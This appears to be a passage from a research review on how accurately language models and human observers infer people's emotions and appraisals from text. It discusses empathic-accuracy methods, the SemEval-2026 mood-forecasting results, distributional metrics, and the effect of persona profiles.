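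Human observers also had difficulty matching the speakers' ratings, and came about as close as the models that read text. The observers' valence ratings, averaged over each monologue, had a concordance of 0.35 with the speaker's rating. A general-purpose model, gpt-oss-20B, reached 0.34 without extra training. Imitating observers better would therefore probably not have helped the models much.

The models did far better on some monologues than on others. gpt-oss-20B rated how personally significant each monologue was to the speaker, from 1 to 5. Its valence predictions had a concordance with the speakers' own ratings of 0.8 for monologues it rated 5, 0.49 for those it rated 4, and almost zero for those it rated 1 or 2. El-Tawil and colleagues suggest that people's words more closely reflect their feelings when the subject matters to them.

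That may be right, but the same model judged the significance and predicted the valence. It may have given high significance ratings to monologues whose speakers made their feelings obvious. The significant monologues may also have been about more extreme events. As with the weddings and car crashes in the invented example, a wider range of events raises agreement even if the model has no more information about anyone. The near-zero correlation the researchers found between significance and valence (0.01 for the monologues) doesn't rule out a wider range, because very pleasant and very unpleasant events could cancel each other out.

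Observers and experiencers also label emotions differently in written conversations. In *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* (Labat, Demeester and Hoste, 2025), 179 people wrote to what they thought was an automated customer-service agent. A human operator wrote the replies, with instructions to steer each conversation towards a positive, neutral or negative ending. After their first conversation, the participants reread it and labelled their own emotions. Their labels differed notably from those of outside annotators, agreeing most for gratitude, anger and neutral messages. Customers tend to express gratitude and anger in words, by thanking the agent or complaining, whereas a polite request can more easily hide disappointment or confusion.

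### What the account itself supplies

Some of CAREBench's high scores for negative emotion words must come from accounts in which the writer names the emotion. The benchmark's chatbot asked people how the situation had left them feeling, and many of the answers became part of the story. One writer, whose family's flight to Disneyland Paris was cancelled just before take-off, wrote that they felt very angry and heartbroken. A model can choose anger for this account from the writer's own words, without inferring it from the events.

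Removing emotion words from an account only partly hides what the writer felt. In one EXPRESS post, the removed word was "afraid", but the post still said the writer was "scared" that a director who had given them a film role would discover their lack of acting experience. In another, the removed words were "panicked" and "depressed", and the writer later mentioned their depression. Crowd-enVENT's researchers hid the words that gave away the emotion, and GPT-4 still matched the writers well on pleasantness. But people also reveal a lot through the details they choose. For example, a writer who calls a customer "entitled" shows whom they blame for the argument.

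More text helps up to a point. Ruder and colleagues found that both GPT-4 and human readers made smaller errors on longer descriptions, but improved little beyond 400 to 500 characters. About 800 of the 1,200 descriptions were much shorter than that, at no more than 100 characters. For 1,000 of the EXPRESS posts, Shu and colleagues compared an extract averaging 353 words with the full post, which averaged 1,353. GPT-4o's accuracy was about 35% with both. Either the extra thousand words contained little about the missing emotion or GPT-4o couldn't use them.

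Using an account well still takes skill, and human observers don't always manage it. One CAREBench writer described the death of a friend's 96-year-old mother. They wrote that it had left them feeling "OK" and that, at their age, they knew how to deal with death. When asked how the event had helped or hurt them, the writer answered that it hadn't really done either. The human observer answered that it had hurt, because someone the writer knew had died. Claude answered, correctly, that it hadn't really hurt. The observer gave the typical reaction even though the text contained evidence that this writer's was different. Claude avoided that mistake, as distinctive accuracy requires.

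Claude did worse when the account left out the relevant fact. Another writer had gone with his wife to see a doctor about pain she had suffered since a difficult birth six years earlier. They both broke down in tears, and they left with a promising diagnosis. The writer said afterwards that the visit had gone much as he expected, because he had been optimistic. Claude, answering as the writer, said that the tears had caught him off guard and that he hadn't expected to leave with hope. That would be a natural reaction after six years without an answer, and nothing in the account indicated that he had felt otherwise.

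## Following one person's feelings over time

To test whether a model can tell a person's better moments from their worse ones, researchers have collected repeated self-reports, either moment by moment during one story or over days or weeks. Models do fairly well when they can read what the person said or wrote at the time, but much worse when they have to predict how the feeling will change next.

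### Rating a feeling on replay

Empathic accuracy is how closely an observer's judgements of a person's thoughts or feelings match that person's own report. The psychologist William Ickes developed a standard way to measure it. A camera films two people talking. Afterwards each of them watches the recording alone, stops it wherever they remember having had a thought or feeling, and writes down what it was. An observer then watches the recording, paused where one of the two stopped it, and writes down what they think that person was thinking or feeling. Independent raters score each guess by how closely its content matches the person's own note.

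A later variant replaces the notes with continuous ratings. Researchers film a person describing an emotional event from their own life. The speaker then watches the recording and moves a dial or slider to show how pleasant or unpleasant they felt at each moment. Observers watch it too, and use the same control to show what they think the speaker felt. The researchers average both sets of ratings over intervals of a few seconds and correlate the two series. An observer scores high if their ratings rise and fall when the speaker's do.

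In *Reading between the lines*, Oded, Rubin and colleagues (2026) compared how accurately language models and people judged the emotions of speakers telling autobiographical stories on film. GPT-4, Claude and Gemini received only transcripts, while 127 students either read the same transcripts or watched the videos. The models were at least as accurate as the students, both overall and for positive and negative emotions separately. The researchers conclude that words alone can support accurate judgements of emotion, and that people may not make full use of them.

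Before publication, the researchers slightly changed how they described what the models did. Their preprint, *Reading Between the Lines*, asked whether the models demonstrate "empathic accuracy". The published abstract uses that term for the human participants and describes the models as accurate in "emotional-appraisal", meaning judging an emotion rather than evaluating an event. The new wording is more modest, since a model could judge emotions accurately without doing whatever people do when they empathise.

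### What a typical listener could also follow

An observer can score well by following a story's emotional course, which most listeners can do. In this invented example, a man describes losing his dog. He and a group of listeners rate six moments from 0 (very unpleasant) to 10 (very pleasant).

| Moment in the story | Average listener's guess | Owner's own rating |
|---|---|---|
| They set off for a walk | 7 | 6 |
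| The dog runs away | 4 | 4 |
| He searches after dark | 2 | 1 |
| Someone phones about an injured dog | 1 | 4 |
| A neighbour sees his dog | 7 | 5 |
| The dog comes home | 9 | 10 |

The average guesses correlate 0.83 with the owner's ratings. They are least accurate for the phone call, which frightened the owner less than listeners expected, perhaps because he could tell that the caller was describing a different dog. This was the only moment when his reaction was clearly unusual, and missing it hardly affects the correlation.

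Asking for one set of ratings after the whole story doesn't avoid the problem. Most people who hear about a bereavement will guess that the speaker felt a lot of sadness and little joy, and usually be right. A model can also outscore individual listeners by making fewer odd guesses, as GPT-4 probably did with crowd-enVENT's readers.

Oded and colleagues' result is therefore good evidence that models can track the feelings in a story from its words, but it doesn't show whether they can detect what is unusual about the speaker. A researcher could test this by repeating the subtraction test described earlier with the average listener's guesses in place of the typical reaction. In the example, a model would do well on this test only if it rated the phone call higher than most listeners did. It might do so if the owner had mentioned the caller's description and most listeners had overlooked it.

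### Repeated reports from service workers

The largest recent comparison of systems that predict a person's feelings over time is SemEval-2026 Task 2. SemEval is an annual series of competitions in which research teams build systems for the same problem and submit predictions for the same test set. The organisers, Nikita Soni and colleagues, used texts that US service-industry workers had written over several years.

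The workers answered the question "How are you feeling?" and placed their own feeling on a grid with five levels of valence and three of arousal. About half of their answers were short essays and the rest were lists of feeling words. The training set contains 2,764 entries from 137 people (Hryhoryeva, Zurinaga and colleagues, 2026, *UKP_Psycontrol at SemEval-2026 Task 2*). They contributed 20 entries each on average, but half contributed 14 or fewer. The test set has 1,737 entries from 91 people, some of whom are also in the training set.

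Most of the variation in these ratings is within people. Noor, Latif and colleagues (2026) calculated in *From Affect Prediction to Affect Forecasting* that stable differences between people account for 33% of the variance in valence and 16% of the variance in arousal. The same person often reported quite different feelings in consecutive entries, which were typically only six and a half hours apart.

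The data have some faults. Hryhoryeva and colleagues mention people whose valence or arousal ratings never change, and texts that are repetitive or contain little information. In one example, a person gave four entries, including the list "Happy, Excited, Motivation, Energy, Mindful", the middle level of valence and the highest level of arousal. The grid labels that combination "Active", so the person may have chosen the word because it suited their energy, without meaning that they felt only neutral. A system that predicts a very pleasant feeling from the list will be marked wrong, while one that has seen the person's earlier ratings can get it right by repeating them.

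### Why there are two scores

The organisers score each system between people and within people. For the between-person score, they average each person's predictions and each person's ratings, then correlate the two sets of averages. This shows whether the system can predict which people generally feel better than others. For the within-person score, they correlate predictions with ratings separately for each person, which shows whether the system can predict when that person felt better or worse than usual.

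A system can predict each person's average feelings correctly but miss how they change over time, or follow the changes but get the averages wrong. Suppose Carla rates three days 4, 3 and 2 for valence, while Dev rates them 2, 1 and 0. A system that always predicts 3 for Carla and 1 for Dev gets both averages right but misses both declines. A system that predicts 3, 2 and 1 for both of them matches each decline but misses that Carla is happier than Dev.

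The organisers then combine the two correlations:

*combined score = tanh((artanh(between) + artanh(within)) / 2)*

The function artanh stretches out correlations close to 1, so a rise from 0.8 to 0.9 counts for more than a rise from 0.1 to 0.2. Its inverse, tanh, turns the average back into a correlation.

Hryhoryeva and colleagues' system came first of 25 teams. It gave GPT-5 example texts with their ratings, taken from the same person's earlier entries if that person was in the training set and from randomly chosen people if not. GPT-5 chose one of fifteen labels, such as "Somewhat content" or "Very sad", and the researchers converted the label into levels of valence and arousal. In trials with a smaller model, asking for numbers directly worked no better. The team also noticed that models tended to choose labels that were too strong, so they tried telling the model to pick the weakest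 level that the text supported.

| Combined score on the test set | Valence | Arousal |
|---|---|---|
| Winning system | 0.667 | 0.554 |
| Organisers' baseline | 0.557 | 0.299 |

The baseline is a simple linear formula applied to the output of BERT, a language model from 2018. GPT-5's advantage over this baseline was larger for arousal than for valence, and came mostly from people who were also in the training set. The winning system ranked sixth for valence. *AI4PC-Howard University at SemEval-2026 Task 2* (Shah, Shah and Aryal, 2026) reports scores of 0.665 for valence and 0.468 for arousal from DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, trained on the official data. A much larger model evidently helped little in judging how pleasant these people felt.

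### What the combined score can hide

The same combined score of 0.667 could come from scores of 0.80 between people and 0.47 within them, or from 0.72 and 0.61. Noor and colleagues report the two parts separately for several systems on the same test set. They trained small models for the task instead of prompting a large one.

| What the system used | Valence, between | Valence, within | Arousal, between | Arousal, within |
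|---|---|---|---|---|
| The person's average rating in training | 0.467 | 0 | 0.356 | 0 |
| The person's last three ratings, averaged | 0.835 | −0.088 | 0.790 | −0.083 |
| Which words the text contains | 0.692 | 0.449 | 0.526 | 0.311 |
| The text, read by DistilBERT | 0.728 | 0.576 | 0.471 | 0.407 |
| The text and a learned profile of the person | 0.719 | 0.594 | 0.470 | 0.429 |
| The text, the profile and recent ratings | 0.748 | 0.574 | 0.482 | 0.414 |

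The average of the last three ratings has the best between-person scores in the table, unsurprisingly, since people's own ratings show how they generally feel. The average from training does worse partly because many people in the test set have no earlier ratings there, so the system gives them everybody's average. The last three ratings are useless for following a person's ups and downs, yet their combined score for valence is still 0.507, not far below the organisers' baseline. A reader who saw only the combined scores could think that a system that merely remembers how people generally feel was following their moods reasonably well.

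The systems that read the text do follow those ups and downs. The best within-person correlations are 0.594 for valence and 0.429 for arousal. The system that also used recent ratings had a combined score of 0.670 for valence, almost the same as GPT-5's. If GPT-5's between-person score for valence was also 0.72 to 0.75, its within-person score was about 0.56 to 0.61.

Some of the remaining gap must come from errors in the self-reports. If these ratings were as noisy as those in the m-Path team's study, correcting for the noise would raise 0.594 to about 0.70. The true correction could differ because the workers chose among only five levels.

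Noor and colleagues also found that the system using text, profile and recent ratings made larger errors for some feelings than for others. Its average error was 0.82 levels when people reported unpleasant feelings and 0.72 when they reported pleasant ones. For arousal, the average error was 0.80 at the highest level and 0.29 at the middle level. The system tended to predict moderate feelings, which keeps squared errors small, as Cronbach's advice to the teacher guessing IQs would suggest. This also makes it least reliable when a person feels unusually bad or agitated.

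### Following a person without knowing them

The within-person score removes a person's general level but not the typical reaction to each situation, which is why the invented typical predictor scored 0.77 within one person. The score therefore doesn't measure distinctive accuracy, even though it concerns one person at a time.

In the workers' data, much of the task is converting descriptions of feelings into ratings. One worker wrote "Tired, Exhausted, Lonely, Sad, Depressed" and chose the second-lowest level of valence. Earlier that day, the same worker had written "Calm, Content, Sluggish, Tired, Serene" and chosen the highest level. These lists are already self-reports, and almost any reader could tell which moment was worse. A system that only learns a weight for each word or pair of words, and applies the same weights to everybody, gets a within-person correlation of 0.449 for valence,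 about three quarters of the best system's. It learns that "happy" and "relaxed" go with high ratings and "tired" and "annoyed" with low ones.

The essays require more inference, and GPT-5 did well on them, with combined scores of 0.685 for valence and 0.500 for arousal. But the essay writers were answering a question about how they felt, so many also named their feelings.

Noor and colleagues provide further evidence that this skill is mostly general. The system that used the text and a learned profile gave everyone outside its training data the same generic profile. For valence, its within-person correlation was 0.590 for people in the training data and 0.597 for new people. For arousal, it did better on the new people (0.521 against 0.324). The two groups may differ in other ways, such as how clearly they write. Still, the system tracked the moods of new people without individual profiles,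 so it must have relied largely on how people in general put their feelings into words.

Individual differences appear in the data. One worker wrote that they were feeling okay and pretty happy, hoped the coming shift wouldn't be too bad, and chose the highest level of valence. Another came home invigorated from the gym, felt calm and relaxed, was excited about a Halloween party, and chose the middle level. From the texts alone, a reader would probably have rated the second worker at least as high as the first. Perhaps the second worker felt less happy than the essay suggests, since it also mentions being sleepy and expecting to be tired after the party, or perhaps the two workers use the scale differently. The within-person score can't show whether a system accounts for such differences, because rating all of the second worker's texts too high by the same amount wouldn't change the system's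 within-person correlation.

### Forecasting the next change

In another part of the competition, teams had to predict how much a person's valence and arousal would change between their latest entry and their next one. They could use everything the person had written and reported so far, but not the text of the next entry. The test set contained one change for each of 46 people.

| Correlation with the actual change, test set | Valence | Arousal |
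|---|---|---|
| Winning system (no text) | 0.675 | 0.683 |
| Baseline using only the previous rating | 0.615 | 0.670 |
| Baseline using the previous rating and the text | 0.430 | 0.405 |

Hryhoryeva and colleagues also won this part, out of 14 teams, but with a different kind of system, a small neural network that used recent ratings, the latest change and a learned profile of each person. Versions that also used the texts did no better on the development data, which teams used to compare designs before the final test. The best correlations for valence were 0.626 without text and 0.621 with it, and for arousal they were 0.654 and 0.610.

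These correlations look as high as those for reading a present feeling, but most of their size comes from arithmetic. The change is the next rating minus the current one, so the current rating is part of what the system has to predict. Someone who has just chosen the highest level can only stay there or go down. If consecutive ratings have the same spread and correlate at ρ, the correlation between the current rating and the change is

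*−√((1 − ρ) / 2)*

If consecutive ratings were unrelated, ρ would be 0 and the formula would give −0.71. A system that predicted a fall after every high rating and a rise after every low one would reach a correlation of 0.71 with the actual changes, even though nobody could predict the next rating better than by guessing the average.

Noor and colleagues found that consecutive ratings correlated 0.337 for valence and 0.239 for arousal across the whole group. With these values, the formula gives 0.58 and 0.62 (ignoring the sign), close to the baseline's 0.615 and 0.670. These modest correlations seem to come mainly from stable differences between people, because the average correlation within individuals was only 0.004 for valence and −0.049 for arousal. A worker who felt better than usual at one prompt was no more likely to feel better than usual at the next.

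The winning system's lead over the baseline is also uncertain. With 46 people, a correlation of 0.675 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.48 to 0.81. Hryhoryeva and colleagues caution against reading much into small differences on the leaderboard, because their own scores varied substantially when they made minor changes to the data.

### Prompted models as forecasters

Large language models did not do well at this when researchers simply prompted them. Hryhoryeva and colleagues gave GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI, examples of people's texts and ratings and asked it to predict the next change. On the development data, its best correlations were 0.469 for valence and 0.607 for arousal, compared with 0.520 and 0.609 for the baseline that used only the previous rating. The model's average errors were slightly smaller than the baseline's (0.934 against 0.987 for valence), but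 overall it had no clear advantage over a formula that ignored the texts.

Newer models also had trouble. In *One and Only at SemEval-2026 Task 2*, Dinh (2026) started with a statistical rule that people tend to return to their average, then let Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.2 adjust its predictions, which made them worse. Dinh attributes this to predictions that varied far too little. Their standard deviation was 0.41, while that of the real changes was 1.73. By Cronbach's rule, a spread that narrow would be right only for predictions that correlated about 0.24 with the real changes. Predictions as accurate as the simple baseline's for valence should have had a standard deviation of about 1.06.

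Including text also lowered the scores of Noor and colleagues' trained systems. A version that combined text with ratings and a profile of the person scored 0.316 for valence and 0.284 for arousal, and removing the text raised these to 0.681 and 0.490. The systems had only about 2,500 changes to learn from, so one that uses hundreds of features of each text may easily learn patterns that don't hold for new entries.

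None of this suggests that the models misunderstood what people had written. One person wrote that they felt good, content and calm and were trying to get some school work done, and chose the highest level of valence. About seven hours later, they wrote that they felt unwell and kept getting dizzy, and chose the lowest. The first text gave no sign of this change, so even a close friend who had read it would have needed to know what was going to happen that day to predict the second feeling.

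Some texts contain clues about how the writer will feel later. The worker who was looking forward to a Halloween party reported the lowest level of arousal at five in the afternoon and the middle level at ten that evening. A reader who noticed the plan might have predicted the rise. Text didn't improve the forecasts, which suggests either that such clues are rare in these entries or that the systems didn't use them well.

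The competition also asked teams to forecast longer-term changes in a person's general level of feeling. Text may have been more useful for this than for predicting the next change. Ho, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *UAlberta at SemEval-2026 Task 2*, ranked first with a neural network that used a language model's representations of the texts. For the next change, they had relied on time-series forecasting, which came third. Other teams found the longer-term forecasts very difficult, especially for valence. Shah and colleagues reached correlations of only 0.046 for valence and 0.348 for arousal. Step-by-step reasoning improved the valence result of Dinh's prompted system from −0.185, but only to 0.129. The systems may have had too little data to learn much, because 92% of the people in the training set had taken part in only one two-week period.

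## Reproducing the differences among people

If a hundred people go through a breakup, some will blame themselves, some will blame their partner and a few will hardly mind. A model that predicts the typical reaction gives the same answer for all of them. Researchers have tested whether models' answers vary in the way people's do. The models tested so far reproduce this variation poorly, and even a model that reproduced it perfectly might not predict how any particular person felt.

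### Asking one question many times

The test needs an event that several people have rated. A researcher asks a model the same question about that event many times, using a setting that lets its answers vary, and treats each answer as if it came from a different person. The researcher then compares the model's ratings with the people's ratings by mean, variance and whole distribution.

Suppose five people rate, from 1 to 5, how much a breakup was the writer's fault, and answer 1, 1, 3, 5 and 5. A model answers 3 all five times. Both means are 3, so the model's error on the mean is zero. But the variance of its ratings is 0, compared with 3.2 for the people's.

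The Wasserstein distance between the two distributions is the smallest average distance that the ratings in one set would have to move to match the other set. Here the two 1s move up by two points, the two 5s move down by two points and the 3 stays put, which gives (2 + 2 + 0 + 2 + 2)/5, or 1.6. A model that answered 2, 2, 3, 4 and 4 would have the same mean but a distance of 0.8.

When the sets differ in size, as with five people and 30 answers from a model, researchers use the share of ratings at or below each point on the scale, written *F*:

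*distance = |F_people(1) − F_model(1)| + |F_people(2) − F_model(2)| + |F_people(3) − F_model(3)| + |F_people(4) − F_model(4)|*

In the example, the people's shares are 0.4, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.6, and the shares for the model that always answers 3 are 0, 0, 1 and 1. Each gap is 0.4, so the total is again 1.6.

The Wasserstein distance between a model's answers and people's answers can't be smaller than the gap between their means. A model whose mean is off by one point therefore has a distance of at least 1, even if its answers vary just as people's do.

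### Closer on means than on variances

Zhou and colleagues ran this test on appraisals in three collections: the 1,200 crowd-enVENT descriptions, with five readers each; the 200 invented stories from Tak and Gratch's first study, with eight readers each; and the 40 COVID-19 posts that both students in Zhan and colleagues' study had rated. Zhou's team asked each model 30 times to put itself in the writer's place and rate a statement from 1 to 5.

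The table gives the average errors on crowd-enVENT for Qwen2.5-72B, the best overall of the four large language models in the main comparison. The fine-tuned model is a smaller model trained on 4,680 other crowd-enVENT descriptions.

| | Error on the mean | Error on the variance | Wasserstein distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random ratings | 1.096 | 1.060 | 1.196 |
| Majority baseline | 1.275 | 0.883 | 1.392 |
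| Fine-tuned model | 0.665 | 0.837 | 0.773 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.852 | 0.736 | 0.945 |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that models capture average ratings adequately but not the variation around them. Even on the averages, Qwen2.5-72B was off by 0.85 points on a five-point scale, which is better than random ratings but not close to the actual averages.

Qwen2.5-72B's error on the variance is 0.736, only 17% lower than the majority baseline's error of about 0.88. The baseline presumably gives the most common rating every time, so its own variance is 0 and its error equals the average variance among the readers.

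No model could have removed all of that error, because the variance among five readers is only a rough estimate of the variance in a larger group. If ratings followed a bell curve, a model that predicted the true variance for each event would still miss the five readers' variance by about 0.48 on average. By that approximation, Qwen2.5-72B achieved a little over a third of the possible improvement.

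The fine-tuned model has the smallest Wasserstein distance mainly because it predicts the mean most accurately. It predicts the variance less accurately than Qwen2.5-72B, probably because its training data had no examples of people disagreeing more about one event than about another. Zhou and colleagues trained it on a single rating per description, which they spread over the neighbouring points on the scale with a bell curve.

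Qwen2.5-72B did about as well on the invented stories, with a variance error of 0.632 against 0.775 for the majority baseline. On the COVID-19 posts the two errors were nearly equal (0.325 and 0.332), but this result means little because each variance was calculated from only two raters.

The model also did better on some appraisals than on others. Its distributions were closest to the readers' for whether an event broke social norms, and among the furthest for whether the writer was responsible, the appraisal that mainly separates guilt from anger.

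### Knowing where people disagree

A researcher can increase the variance of a model's answers by making them all more random, but getting the model to vary more on the questions that divide people than on those they agree about is harder. For example, readers of a story may agree that the event mattered to the writer but disagree about whether the writer was in control. A model that reproduced this pattern would vary its answers about control more than its answers about importance.

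Sun and colleagues tested this on the 500 CAREBench accounts that five observers had rated. For each of 22 appraisals, they questioned each model repeatedly and compared the variance of its answers with that of the observers' ratings. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that ranking the appraisals by variance gives the same order for the model and the observers.

| Model | Rank correlation | How often the model varied most on the appraisal that divided observers most |
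|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5-9B | 0.204 | 5.4% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 0.087 | 4.6% |
| PsyLLM | 0.080 | 5.4% |
| EmoLlama | −0.063 | 3.4% |

Picking one of the 22 appraisals at random would be right 4.5% of the time, so one model did worse than chance and the others did barely better. PsyLLM was trained on counselling dialogues and EmoLlama was trained to analyse emotions, but neither had an advantage here.

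Sun and colleagues conclude that current models have not acquired the mechanisms needed to capture differences among observers, but this part of the study covered only these four models. All four are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download them, and none has more than about 13 billion parameters. The study did not include Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.2 in this part, although they were best at predicting the writers' own answers. Each variance among observers was also calculated from only five people, so even a perfect model would have had a correlation well below 1.

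### Why random answers are not a population

Repeated answers differ because a language model calculates a probability for each possible answer and then picks one at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Suppose a model gives the rating 4 a probability of 0.7, 5 a probability of 0.2 and 3 a probability of 0.1. At a temperature of 1, it uses those probabilities. At 0, it always answers 4. At 2, the probabilities become about 0.52, 0.28 and 0.20. Raising the temperature therefore makes the answers more varied without adding any information about people.

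Zhou and colleagues tried temperatures from 0 to 1.5 and, for each model, kept the one that best matched the human ratings. For Qwen2.5-72B this was 1.5, the highest they tried, and it lowered the error on the variance from 0.870 to 0.736. They warn that such a result can't establish that a model captures human variation, because the variance changes so easily with temperature.

The higher temperature also lowered the model's error on the mean, from 1.021 to 0.852, likely because its most probable answers were too extreme. An answer of 5, the top of the scale, can vary only downwards, so randomness moves the average towards the middle. When several people disagree, their average also tends to be near the middle.

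The larger problem is that repeated answers from a model don't reproduce the consistent differences among people. Someone who blames herself for a breakup may also blame herself for a lost job and an argument with a friend, while somebody else blames other people for all three. But a model's answer in which the writer is to blame for the breakup isn't connected to any particular answer about the argument. If we treat each answer as a separate person, all the variation between these "people" is error in the ratings, not a person effect or a person-by-situation effect.

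*Too Categorical to be Human* (2025, since revised) provides evidence that people's differences are stable. Seventy-two people in the United States each imagined themselves in 30 everyday situations and rated them on 17 appraisals. The researchers split each person's situations randomly into two halves and found that individual differences in one half correlated 0.66 with those in the other. Part of this correlation could come from how people use rating scales, since someone who avoids the ends of a scale does so in both halves. Independent answers from one model would show a correlation of about zero.

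Tak and Gratch asked GPT-4 about each story eight times, and similarly describe it as "essentially a single rater with some random noise". They set its temperature to 0, so there was very little noise.

A model's uncertainty could still reflect real disagreement. If it had learned that people are divided over who is to blame for breakups, it might give substantial probabilities to both 1 and 5, and repeated sampling would produce both answers. If so, its answers should vary most where people disagree most, but in Sun and colleagues' test they mostly did not.

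### Extreme ratings and uniform emotions

Tak and Gratch found that GPT-4's ratings of the invented stories were concentrated at one or both ends of the scales, while people's ratings tended more towards the middle. GPT-4's high correlations with people's average ratings don't show this, because correlation doesn't measure differences in spread.

Tak and Gratch also used a program to cluster stories with similar appraisal ratings. It found 12 clusters in the people's ratings and 20 in GPT-4's. GPT-4's ratings separated kinds of emotional situation more finely and sharply than the people's did.

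*Too Categorical to be Human* examines this tendency in eight newer models. Its 270 situations cover 15 emotions, and both people and models were told which emotion they had felt, as in "Imagine that you recently..." followed by an event and "you felt guilt". Every model's appraisals differed less than people's between situations involving the same emotion, and more between situations involving different emotions.

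A classifier identified the emotion from the appraisals much better when they came from models (average F1 between 0.63 and 0.80) than when they came from people (0.26). People may feel guilty about something they did on purpose, something they did carelessly or something they could hardly have prevented, so their appraisals differ. The models' appraisals were closer to a single standard pattern for guilt. Each situation had fewer than four human ratings on average, which makes the human appraisals noisier, but the researchers report that their results held when they controlled for this.

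Leaving out the name of the emotion reduced the difference but did not remove it. Newer models did not do better. GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.7 Flash were among the models with the least variation within an emotion and the clearest separation between emotions. The models also resembled one another more than random groups of participants did, so combining answers from several models would not be enough to reproduce the variety among people.

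These findings concern differences between situations, not between people. The researchers averaged the participants' ratings of each situation before comparing them with the models', and they say their conclusions don't extend to differences among individuals. The comparison doesn't test whether a model that treats every case of guilt alike would miss how two people's guilt differs, though that seems likely.

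### Differences among observers and among experiencers

In the tests by Zhou and colleagues and by Sun and colleagues, readers judged events that had happened to someone else. Their ratings differ partly because a short text leaves out details, so they may not vary the way ratings from people who lived through such events would.

For example, all five readers of the funeral description chose sadness. The writer, who had organised the funeral, felt proud, and other organisers may feel proud, relieved or numb. Conversely, readers may disagree about an ambiguous text even if nearly everyone who lived through the event it describes would feel the same.

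This also makes it unclear whether a model should reproduce the readers' variation. Zhou and colleagues told the models to reconstruct how the writer saw the event, a task with one right answer. A model that predicted the writer's rating perfectly would give the same rating all 30 times and get a poor score for variance. Some of the readers' variation consists of mistakes that a better observer would make less often.

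A better test would use people's reports of their own feelings about something they had all experienced. Pictures make this practical. *Visual Affect Analysis* (Nowicki, Marciniak and colleagues, 2026) used three collections of pictures that psychologists had assembled to evoke emotions. The collections contain 1,676 pictures in all, each rated by 39 to 70 viewers. With that many viewers, researchers can measure disagreement much more precisely. If ratings follow a bell curve, the variance among 60 viewers typically differs from the variance in the whole population by about 15%, compared with about 54% for five readers.

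Models that can process images rated each picture 50 times. Their average ratings correlated 0.71, 0.76 and 0.82 with the viewers' averages in the three collections. The correlations were much higher for valence (above 0.84) than for arousal (0.44 to 0.52). The models also tended to overestimate how strongly people would react.

However, the question was how much of an emotion a picture would evoke in an average person. The 50 answers are therefore estimates of one typical reaction, so there is no reason to expect them to vary as the reactions of 50 viewers do. Nowicki and colleagues acknowledge this, calling the spread of the answers "a proxy for, not a model of" the variability among people. They also gave two models details about each viewer of the AI-generated pictures, but this had only small and inconsistent effects.

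In *Too Categorical to be Human*, several people rated how they themselves would appraise each imagined event, and the researchers kept the individual ratings. They point out that their data could be used to study individual differences, although imagining an event is not the same as living through it.

### The right distribution for the wrong people

A model could exactly match the set of ratings from people who shared an experience without predicting which person gave which rating. In Lakey's example, three people rated their anxiety at a funeral 9, 5 and 8, and the typical reaction was 7.3. The table compares three invented predictors.

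| | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Wasserstein distance | RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-report | 9 | 5 | 8 | | |
| Right ratings, wrong people | 5 | 8 | 9 | 0 | 2.94 |
| Typical reaction for everyone | 7.3 | 7.3 | 7.3 | 1.56 | 1.70 |
| Half of each person's departure from it | 8.2 | 6.2 | 7.7 | 0.78 | 0.85 |

The first predictor matches the distribution exactly but has the largest errors for individuals. It predicts that Person 1, the most anxious of the three, will be the calmest. The last predictor's predictions vary too little to match the distribution, but they put all three people in the right order and are the most accurate for each person. Matching the distribution is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for predicting individuals accurately.

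The first predictor's mistake generalizes beyond the three numbers in that example. Suppose a model reproduces the exact distribution of people's ratings of an event, but predicts each person's rating by drawing one at random from it. The person's rating and the draw vary independently around the same mean, so the expected squared error is twice the variance. Predicting the mean for everybody would give an expected squared error equal to the variance. With a variance of 0.88, the RMSE is about 1.33 for random draws and 0.94 for the mean. A model that reproduces the spread of ratings without matching them to the right people therefore predicts individuals less accurately than one that predicts the mean for everybody.

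Predicting the distribution is still useful. A model that predicts a mix of reactions to breakups, rather than sadness for everyone, has a reason to be less confident about how a particular person felt, and to ask. But a correct estimate that 30% of people feel relieved after a breakup doesn't show whether this person is one of them.

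## Whether knowledge of the person improves the prediction

To predict which people feel relieved after a breakup, a model needs information about each person. Researchers have tried giving models a profile of the person's traits and demographics, earlier reports of their feelings, and their own thoughts about the event. Profiles and earlier reports have helped a little, and only in some tests. The person's own thoughts have helped more consistently, but they often come close to revealing the emotion the model has to predict.

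### Traits and demographics

A typical profile combines demographics such as age and gender with the Big Five personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (a tendency towards anxiety and low mood). A persona prompt gives the model this profile before it answers.

Zhou et al. and Sun et al. both added profiles to their tests of whether models reproduce the spread of readers' appraisal ratings. Zhou et al. paired each event with a different profile each time they asked a model about it. The table compares each model's errors without and with profiles.

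| Study and model | Wasserstein distance | Error on the mean | Error on the variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou: Qwen2.5-7B | 1.078 → 0.958 | 0.919 → 0.826 | 0.817 → 0.756 |
| Zhou: Qwen2.5-72B | 0.945 → 0.948 | 0.852 → 0.836 | 0.736 → 0.714 |
| Zhou: Llama 3.1-8B | 1.094 → 1.086 | 0.904 → 1.008 | 0.826 → 0.817 |
| Zhou: Llama 3.3-70B | 1.012 → 0.967 | 0.926 → 0.841 | 0.820 → 0.811 |
| Sun: Qwen 3.5-9B | 0.992 → 0.935 | 0.936 → 0.874 | 0.816 → 0.772 |
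| Sun: Llama 3.1-8B | 0.978 → 1.087 | 0.819 → 0.895 | 0.858 → 0.890 |
| Sun: PsyLLM | 0.908 → 0.960 | 0.697 → 0.750 | 0.833 → 0.828 |
| Sun: EmoLlama | 1.245 → 1.246 | 1.102 → 1.098 | 0.892 → 0.886 |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that profiles play a vital role, while Sun and colleagues call their effects unstable. Their results are more alike than these conclusions suggest. Both studies tested Llama 3.1-8B, and in both, profiles made its average ratings less accurate. Profiles also improved the small Qwen models on all three measures in both studies. Much of the difference therefore comes from the other models. Zhou's team included Llama 3.3-70B, which improved with profiles, while Sun's team included two models specialised in counselling or emotion, which did not.

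The texts and settings may also have contributed. Crowd-enVENT's descriptions are much shorter than CAREBench's, so a profile may have supplied more missing information. Zhou's team chose the best temperature for each model, whereas Sun's team used 0.7 for every model.

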